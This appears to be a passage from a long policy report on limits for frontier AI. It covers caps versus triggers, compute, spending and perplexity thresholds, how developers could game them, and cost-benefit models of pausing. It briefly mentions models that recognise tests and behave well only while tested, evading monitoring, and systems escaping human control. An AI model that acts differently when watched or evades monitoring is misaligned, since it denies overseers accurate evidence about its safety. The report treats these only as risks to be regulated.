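Here N is the population, and κ is the number of users needed to be sure of learning something, so the test never needs more than κ users. α, which is below 1, describes how the chance of learning rises with the size of the test. Λ is the value of the information relative to the harm of exposing one more person. With a population of 100 million, a κ of 1 million, an α of 0.5 and a Λ of 0.01, the regulator should allow 250,000 users. A developer whose Λ was twice as high would want a million, so the regulator has to cap the test as well as require it.

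Companies sometimes limit releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to reveal risks before wider use. But a test on users can't prevent harm during training or inside the company. If release is irreversible, the test results also come too late to use, and the best policy in their model is to allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. The argument for detailed approval rules is therefore weaker for systems that might escape human control than for ordinary products.

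### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. Some sectors could not switch back if a disaster came. People become more optimistic with each year without one. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, about a 10% chance each year that it arrives. Ten quiet years would reduce the 20% to about 8%.

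In one economic model, adoption of a risky new technology should start slowly and accelerate as confidence in it grows, beginning in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Suppose the new technology is twice as productive as the old one and improves by 3% a year, compared with 1% for the old one. People discount the future at 5% a year, and each sector has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back. At first, a sector should adopt the technology only if the yearly damage from a disaster would be less than about 1.8 times what the technology produces there. After ten years without a disaster, that limit rises to about 3.1 times, even if the productivity gap stays the same.

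If the technology improved by 4% a year instead of 3%, the initial figure would fall from 1.8 to about 1.4. Faster progress is therefore a reason to adopt the technology more slowly, because the potential damage grows with its abilities and a short delay gives up little compared with the gains still to come.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes can achieve the ideal path if each sector has its own rate. If that is impractical, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors may help. Taxes work better in their model than in Koh and Sanguanmoo's because everyone learns the same things at the same time, so the regulator doesn't have to guess what firms know. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn just as quickly no matter how few sectors adopt the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting, and the case for delay is weaker.

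### How to revise a limit, and how revision fails

Most of these models imply that rules should change with the evidence. *Adaptive regulation* means building that change into the rule from the start. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for new technologies, with periodic reviews to keep up with technical change and retrospective reviews to learn from experience. The paper draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea that regulation is a technology with its own benefits and risks.

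A regulator can state in advance what evidence would change the limit. In the earlier example, the limit should rise to level 2 once the chance of harm falls below 18%. If every safe system passes a certain test and half of harmful systems fail it, a pass would reduce the chance of harm from 30% to just under 18%. The regulator could therefore promise to raise the limit for any developer whose system passes.

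Revision can also fail in the same example. If developers learn to train systems for the test, so that only a tenth of harmful ones fail, a pass reduces the chance of harm only to about 28%. A regulator that still trusted the test would raise the limit, and society could expect to lose about 6. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* classes getting round a rule as a "reactive" risk, along with public backlash. It recommends preparing to cope with harm as well as to prevent it.

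Regulators can also lose their independence. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a 2025 review of financial sandboxes by Allen, who found that regulators had become "cheerleaders and sponsors" for the firms they had selected, and that harmful products such as predatory loans spread as a result. Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret this as a hidden subsidy below the limit, which makes firms less likely to stop when they see bad news. Weitzman raised the related concern in 1974 that an agency can adjust a rule more quickly than a legislature can, but may also give in more easily to special interests.

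Delay is also a problem, since laws usually lag behind technology. If a review is late, a fixed cap stays in force and may stop harmless systems, whereas a cap with an expiry date lapses and may let harmful ones through. The legislature should decide which risk to accept when it writes the rule. If harm would be irreversible, the legislature has good reason to keep the cap until someone makes the case for raising it.

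### Assumptions to check

Someone who cites these results in support of a cap on AI should check that the following assumptions hold.

1. **The developer accepts more risk than society would.** If fear of lawsuits makes a company more cautious than the public would want, its decision to stop isn't evidence that society should want to stop.
2. **The developer knows everything the regulator knows.** An intelligence agency may have information that companies lack, in which case a developer could stop for reasons the regulator knows to be mistaken.
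3. **Scaling is irreversible.** If it isn't, testing followed by approval or withdrawal may be better.
4. **A harmful technology does more harm at a larger scale.** This has to be true of the quantity that the rule actually caps.
5. **The limit covers total risk.** A cap on each developer doesn't restrict how many developers reach it.
6. **Nobody can profitably break the rule.** Suppose the penalty for going to level 2 is a fine of 60 and the regulator catches one offender in five. A developer that cares only about the average cost will treat the cap as a tax of 12, which is the tax that failed in the example.
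7. **The rule covers the developers that matter.** Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for a race between firms, but all the firms in it are subject to the same limit.

The last of these is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose a country caps its developers at level 1. The outcome is worth 4 if nobody overtakes them, but −20 on average if a careless foreign rival does and goes to level 2. Without a cap, a domestic developer gets to level 2 first, and the outcome is worth −9 on average. The cap is therefore worse than no limit if the chance of being overtaken exceeds about 54%. If the rival were no more dangerous than the domestic developer, the cap would achieve less than it would without a rival, but it could not be worse than having no limit.

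Replacing the cap with a tax wouldn't necessarily help, since a tax, like a cap, slows domestic developers but not their foreign rivals. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) studies governments that control pollution crossing their borders. It finds that, if their uncertainties are independent, each government should still choose between a price and a quantity by comparing the slopes of its own costs and benefits. A regulator worried about foreign developers should therefore ask whether an agreement could bring them under the limit and, if not, whether the limit should be higher.

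## Choosing what to measure and where to draw the line

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can see exactly how far a developer has scaled, and a harmful technology does more harm at a larger scale. Real regulators can't observe danger directly, so they have to limit a proxy for it. If they choose a poor proxy, the limit can both stop harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

### Four tests for a proxy

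A proxy is good if systems with higher values are generally more dangerous, regulators can check it before any harm occurs, developers can't easily change it without changing the danger, and a given value will mean roughly the same thing in five years as it does today. None of the four main candidates meets all four criteria.

| Proxy | Tracks the danger | Checkable before harm | Hard to game | Keeps its meaning |
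|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly | Yes, even before training | Fairly, if the rule counts every stage of training | No, because methods improve |
| Spending | Weakly | Yes, from budgets | No | No, because computing also gets cheaper |
| Capability tests | Best of the four | Only once there is a model to test | No, if developers train for the tests | Only until models reach the top score |
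| Perplexity (how well a model predicts text) | Only for the first stage of training | Yes, by forecast and then by measurement | Only with expert auditors | Only if the test text and the way of scoring it stay fixed |

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule misspecified when the proxy in its text doesn't serve the rule's purpose. A rule can be overinclusive, covering conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover, or underinclusive, missing conduct it should have covered. For an AI limit, these errors are false positives and false negatives. Lawmakers often accept some of both. A 55-mile-per-hour speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but police can enforce it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely.

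The article's examples show how a proxy can fail the last two tests. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were never legally in orbit. The Soviets did not agree to a better definition until 1979.

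In 1992 Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common, so it passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which put royalties on devices that copied digital music. Its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive, which made the Act obsolete within six years. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the Act didn't cover a device that copied from hard drives.

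Broader wording is also risky. Congress aimed a 1998 ban on decryption technology at physical "black boxes" for pirates, but courts applied it to software and even to links to software, which brought it into conflict with free speech.

### The limits as they stand in December 2026

The limits in force all work by triggering duties for developers. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold, and can change the threshold as technology improves.

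California's threshold of 10^26 operations counts computation used in the original training run, in fine-tuning, and in reinforcement learning, where developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. From January 2027 a state agency will every year recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The bill legislators first passed covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that prohibition and brought the definitions close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15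 days in California.

The caps are still proposals. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, with its ceiling of 10^24, would also restrict research into more efficient training. Aguirre's proposal would also limit how fast a system may compute when running. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This prohibition applies to the danger itself rather than a proxy, but nobody can tell from its wording whether a particular training run is legal, so a government enforcing it would still have to choose a proxy.

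Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026, six AI firms signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

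| Limit | Where the line is | Trigger or cap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Trigger | In force |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Trigger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's | Trigger | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | 10^24 operations | Cap | Proposal |
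| Aguirre's cap | 10^27 operations at first | Cap | Proposal |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Any superintelligence | Cap, with no number | Public appeal |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Perplexity and other measures | Cap that rises as safeguards improve | Proposal |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | Neither, since it only imposes a delay | Voluntary |

### The 2024 argument about compute

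Heim and Koessler argued for compute as a first filter in 2024, when developers were improving models mainly by training them with more computation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, reaches a similar conclusion, partly because a threshold can exempt small developers. The article also explains that compute predicts a model's average error in predicting text better than it predicts practical abilities. The error falls smoothly as compute increases, but abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, but for some dangerous tasks success may be all that matters.

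The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in the same year. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable to support a fixed number, and pointed out that small new models often outperformed much larger old ones. If governments did use thresholds, she wanted the thresholds to change over time and include other measures of risk. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed California's failed 2024 frontier AI bill, objected to regulating models at all and thought the law should instead address how people use them. By 2025 he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan were proposing rules for companies that spend heavily on AI research rather than for individual models.

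Compute estimates may leave out some of the ways developers have since found to improve models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that such estimates usually cover only the final run of pretraining, the stage of training in which a model first learns to predict huge amounts of text. When the article was written, later stages took far less compute than pretraining. Developers now get large gains from reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer before they answer. The European and Californian definitions count later stages of training, but neither counts the compute a model uses when answering.

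### How a fixed compute line drifts

As methods improve, a developer can reach the same ability with less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress. They trained small models with different combinations of public methods and public data from each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

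The table applies both rates to an ability that takes 10^26 operations when a regulator sets the line there.

| Years after the regulator sets the line | Compute needed if efficiency grows 1.9-fold a year | Compute needed if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

At the faster rate, a developer could build the same model three years later with a sixteenth of the compute, and even a threshold of 10^25 operations would not cover it. The true rate at the frontier could be higher than either estimate. Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones.

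A fixed line also catches more models over time, because developers keep using more compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that the compute used for notable and frontier models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024. If a company's largest model uses a tenth of the permitted compute and its use grows 4.5-fold a year, it will reach the line in about 18 months. The line may therefore catch ordinary models from companies once far behind the frontier, while an ability that worried the regulator at the start becomes available in models below the line.

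This has probably happened already. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. If California counts operations as he does, its definition of a frontier model leaves out some of the most capable models in the world. The totals may be higher if his figure, which is for a single training run, excludes some of the later training that the statute counts. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher than California's trigger, so it would probably have allowed all of these models.

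McCandlish's disclosure supports Hooker's view of fixed thresholds more than anything available in 2024 did. It weakens Heim and Koessler's position less, because they wanted only a first filter, and a government can fix the filter by lowering the number. It is a bigger problem for anyone who proposes a cap at 10^26 or 10^27, since a cap that high would not restrict the models that currently worry people.

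### Spending and capability tests

A spending threshold, like the $100 million in New York's original bill, is easy to understand and spares small companies. But a company can move costs to a supplier or build its own chips, and a fixed sum buys more compute every year. If each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute and training becomes 2.5 times as efficient, the same budget will buy 3.5 times as much effective compute after one year and about 43 times as much after three. A revenue threshold, like California's $500 million line, has the more limited use of determining which companies can afford extra duties, and it can do this whether or not revenue makes a model dangerous.

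Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger. A regulator worried about AI-designed pathogens would learn more from a good test of biological skill than from any count of operations. However, a developer can run the test only after at least partly training the model, which is too late if the danger arises during training. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so a dangerous model might behave well only during tests.

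Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A cap at 95% would therefore never have stopped any model. A cap at 85% would have stopped GPT-4 but could not have distinguished among the models that followed.

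Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids some of this by combining many benchmarks into one index, so harder tests can take over from the old ones. It also compares the index with the compute used for each model to estimate how fast software is improving. A regulator could use such an estimate to lower a compute line every year. The result would still depend on which tests the index included, and a general index could miss a specialised danger.

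### Perplexity as a shared measure

Perplexity is another candidate. To measure it, a developer shows the model text that it hasn't seen and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it. For N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Researchers also call this measure pretraining loss, and lower values are better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

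Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In his view, most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a better predictor of text, while other techniques mainly put that intelligence to use. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone.

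Eight days later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence in their statement for OpenAI and suggested perplexity as the measure. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need adequate safeguards before each step up. Altman added that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grew. This would be a cap at any given moment, but each change to it would depend on a detailed judgement about safeguards.

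A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, which is that it accounts for improvements in pretraining, and these have recently been very fast. A developer that finds a more efficient way to pretrain gets a lower perplexity from the same number of operations.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so a regulator who chose a limit using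 the old trend would have far less time to prepare than expected.

The evidence for the acceleration comes from one company's data, and people disagree about the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the new rate may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a suspicion that the change is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. He doubts this, but notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

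### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work with other companies on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The measure leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary by oaoage, lists the losses of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability.

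| Model | Log-perplexity (approximate) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason before answering. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. A compute cap might have failed in the same way, since GPT-4.5 was an unusually large model. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Tracking only perplexity during that period would have missed nearly all of the company's progress.

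Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game. He argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article.

A developer could get around a limit on pre-training perplexity by raising its model's perplexity without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, gives the extreme example of a model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. The model could be extremely capable without ever using Z, but its perplexity would be infinite. A subtler change would also work. If a developer trains its model to give one token in every thousand a probability of 10^−30, log-perplexity rises by about 0.07, which cancels out more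 than five months of progress at the recent rate. Auditors could catch this by inspecting the training data or by training the model briefly to recover what the developer had suppressed. Some cases would be harder to judge, such as a company that stops training its models to predict the next token and adopts a different objective.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and he says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, the limit could make each step in capability more dangerous.

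He would track perplexity and three other things: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The other three are closer to the danger but harder to measure, as METR found when it studied the speed-up at Anthropic.

Larsen and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They expect people to notice the most blatant gaming and improve the standard. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better methods that companies weren't allowed to use, and that a company could apply them all at once when the limit rose. At the recent rate of progress, a six-month freeze would let about 0.08 of improvement in log-perplexity accumulate, more than the difference between 0.76 and 0.70. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining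 methods, which would be much harder to check than a single number.

Even an honest measurement may be a poor guide to capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, describes a METR research note on why OpenAI's perplexity has broken from its trend while broader capability indices have not. The researchers tentatively suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Companies would also have to agree on what text to test their models on. Each currently uses its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses are falling but not their levels. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

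Compute and perplexity each capture some changes that the other misses. Compute, if counted across every stage of training, rises when a company does more reinforcement learning, which perplexity misses. When pretraining becomes more efficient, perplexity falls, but compute doesn't reflect the improvement. A trigger that applied when a model crossed either threshold would still be simple, and a developer would have to evade both. It would not catch more efficient reinforcement learning methods, so there would still be a reason to test the finished model.

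### Drafting the rule

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends that lawmakers use as few proxies as they can, review rules often and update them quickly, and state a rule's purpose in its text. For a limit on frontier AI, a drafter could apply this advice as follows:

1. **State the harm the limit is meant to prevent.** This helps courts with ambiguous words, though it won't rescue a clear mistake. The judges in the MP3 case recognised that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act" and still followed the text.
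2. **Say what counts.** "Training compute" should include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the computing used to produce training data. For perplexity, the rule should specify the test text, who keeps it secret and how to adjust for different tokens.
3. **Let a named body change the number.** The European Commission can do this itself, while California's agency has to wait for the legislature.
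4. **Provide a way in and a way out.** The EU can designate a dangerous model below the line and exempt a harmless one above it. Each decision needs detailed evidence, but only for the few models in dispute.
5. **Try to break the rule before adopting it.** The drafter can ask engineers how they would build the system the rule is meant to stop without crossing the line. Someone who had asked this in 1967 might have thought of a missile that came down before completing an orbit.

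The drafter then has to choose the number. For a cap on compute, suppose that D is the lowest amount at which danger seems plausible with today's methods, g is the yearly gain in efficiency, T is the number of years before anyone can revise the cap, and m is an allowance for improvements made after training. The cap should then be no higher than:

L = D / (m × g^T)

If D is 10^27, g is 2.5, m is 3 and revision takes two years, the cap should be about 5 × 10^25. If D could be anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28, the cap could be anywhere from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26, and careful drafting cannot narrow that range. A regulator writing a trigger can use the lowest plausible D, because it matters little if the trigger catches a harmless model, but advocates of a cap need better evidence about where danger begins.

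Revising the cap more often also allows it to be higher. If D is 10^27 and the cap is revised every six months instead of every two years, it could be about 2 × 10^26, four times as high for the same protection.

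## Counting the cost of stopping harmless systems

A regulator who sets a cap low enough to satisfy the most worried experts will probably stop some models that would have done no harm. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much is lost, which varies enormously with how much the limit stops and for how long.

### One model or a whole line of development

Suppose a regulator blocks one harmless model while its rivals stay on sale. If the blocked model would have been worth $2 billion to its users and the best rival is worth $1.8 billion to them, the users lose only $200 million. The developer loses money too, but it can change the model and apply again.

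If the regulator stops every model beyond a certain scale, and scaling would have been safe, users have no close substitute and lose everything that larger models would have added. In the earlier table, imposing the cap when scaling is safe gives up 80 of the 100 units that scaling would bring.

A regulator can learn from its mistakes about single models because it makes many such decisions and can check some of them later. But if it stops a whole line of development that was harmless, it makes that mistake only once and may never discover it, because nobody builds the models that would have shown there was no danger.

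Both mistakes do much less harm under a trigger, because the developer can still release the model. Winter and Bullock say in *Radical Optionality* that reporting duties, whistleblower protections and government testing would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies, and that taxpayers would bear most of the cost. But they give no figures, and a mandatory test before release could delay a product for months, so the claim needs checking for each measure.

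### The break-even probability

Let F be the cost of stopping something harmless, N the cost of failing to stop something dangerous, and p the probability of danger. Stopping is the better choice on average if pN is greater than (1 − p)F, which means that p has to exceed:

p* = F / (F + N)

Suppose a model is worth $2 billion if it is harmless and does $10 billion of damage if it is dangerous. A regulator could ban it or require tests that cost $5 million and would prevent half the damage.

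| Decision | Cost if the model is harmless (F) | Cost of not acting if it is dangerous (N) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require tests | $5 million | $4.995 billion | 0.1% |
| Ban it, when users have a close substitute | $200 million | $10 billion | 2% |
| Ban it, when they have none | $2 billion | $10 billion | 17% |

The same evidence can therefore justify a trigger but be far too weak to justify a cap. In the earlier table, adopting the cap instead of no limit is worthwhile above a probability of about 14%, or 80 / (80 + 500). The same formula gives the earlier 46% threshold for replacing detailed rules with the cap, as 60 / (60 + 70).

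N should include only the harm the limit would prevent. If a banned developer has a 50% chance of building the same model abroad, N falls to $5 billion and the break-even probability for a ban without substitutes rises from 17% to 29%.

A regulator who has no trustworthy probability can still check whether every credible estimate falls on the same side of the break-even point. If the estimates fall on both sides, the regulator can minimise regret by choosing the limit whenever N is larger than F.

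### When dangerous models are rare

If few models are dangerous, even a fairly good test will flag more harmless models than dangerous ones. Suppose 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would catch nine of the 10 dangerous ones and flag 99 of the 990 harmless ones, which is 11 harmless models for each dangerous one caught. If only 1 model in 1,000 were dangerous, it would flag about 111 harmless models for each dangerous one caught.

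At the original rate, a flagged model has an 8% chance of being dangerous. That is easily enough to justify more tests. It justifies a ban only when users have a close substitute, and in that case the ban is justified even though the regulator would be wrong 11 times out of 12.

A second test could change this if it is as accurate as the first and its errors are unrelated. About eight dangerous models and 10 harmless ones would then fail both tests. A model that fails twice would have a 45% chance of being dangerous, so banning it would be justified even without substitutes, though the ban would miss about two of the 10 dangerous models. If the two tests share a flaw, the same harmless models will fail both, and the regulator will learn much less from the second test.

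A compute cap stops every model above the line without testing it, so if 1 in 100 of those models is dangerous, the cap stops 99 harmless models for each dangerous one. But people who put the risk from scaling at 1% may mean that there is a 1% chance that nearly all large models are dangerous, rather than that 1 in 100 is. In that case, the cap stops either almost only dangerous models or only harmless ones, and the regulator can't expect its errors to average out over many models.

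### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is the most useful attempt to estimate the cost of halting advanced AI as a whole. Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of human extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so people value a year of life at roughly six times what they consume in it. As they get richer, this ratio rises and they become less willing to gamble with their lives. They should stop using the AI once the ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

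If the risk is 1% a year, they should stop when the ratio reaches 10. The timing depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich people already are, so they should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling, so they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the target ratio is five. The ratio is already higher than that, so they should never start. Jones describes these risk figures as "completely made up".

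In a fuller version of the model, people face the whole risk at the moment they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

These figures are break-even probabilities. Here F is the difference between life with successful AI and life without it, and N is the value of everything people would have had without it. When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because well-being has a ceiling. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk a great deal. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change the chance of being alive.

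Jones finds the top row unappealing because, if γ is 1 or lower, people should accept any chance of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption. If he is right to set those values aside, the most important question is whether advanced AI would greatly extend life. Someone who expects it mainly to make people richer should accept an extinction risk of only a few percent, while someone who expects it to halve death rates should accept a risk of more than 25%.

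Caring more about the distant future doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable either. When Jones nearly removes discounting, the acceptable risk in the infinite-consumption case falls to 3.1% for a γ of 2 and 0.9% for a γ of 3. If death rates also halve, it rises to about 91% for both, because many future generations would live longer and, with birth rates unchanged, more people would be alive. Readers who don't think a larger population is better in itself have reason to distrust the 91%. But in Jones's simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans still justifies a 50% risk.

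In his model, Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's own risk is the same. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than that should accept less risk. Jones also compares using the AI with never using it. He notes that delay may be better if safety research can reduce the risk, and that his calculation applies once it can't. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause was best under certain assumptions.

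### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prices delay for people who are alive now. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone was below 97%:

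1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

In the earlier formula, each person loses 1,360 years of life expectancy from a false positive and 40 from a false negative. The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years for remaining life expectancy after success. If success would only raise it from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk, since the choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. If people have an average of 40 years left, about 2.5% of them die each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% today, waiting a year increases life expectancy only if it cuts that chance by about two percentage points. This assumes success would bring 1,400 years of life. If it would bring 60, a cut of about a third of a point would be enough. A regulator could ask an advocate of a pause how much each year of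 waiting would reduce the risk, and compare the answer with figures like these.

The best delay in Bostrom's main models is usually less than 10 years. It is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but steady progress. If progress is very fast, people soon have little left to gain by waiting, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. Valuing future years less than present ones generally makes the best delay longer, but can make it shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

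Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the real system, and he assumes they would make very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for about another year. In many scenarios he would reach that stage as quickly as possible and then pause for months or a few years. He finds that a policy that responds to safety tests does better than any fixed date, since people can launch early when systems pass and wait when they fail.

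This favours a pause triggered late in development over a cap today. But Bostrom assumes that people can safely build and study the system before releasing it, and that someone could impose the pause at that point despite the pressure on companies to compete.

The calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations, and Bostrom says in a note to the online version that other important factors would affect which timeline was best overall. People who give weight to the billions who might live later would accept much less risk. Interests also differ among people alive today, since the old and the sick gain more from an early launch, while the young have more time to wait. Some of the people Bostrom wants to save object to his argument. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65, calls the accelerationism of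 Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Benefits that a cap leaves alone

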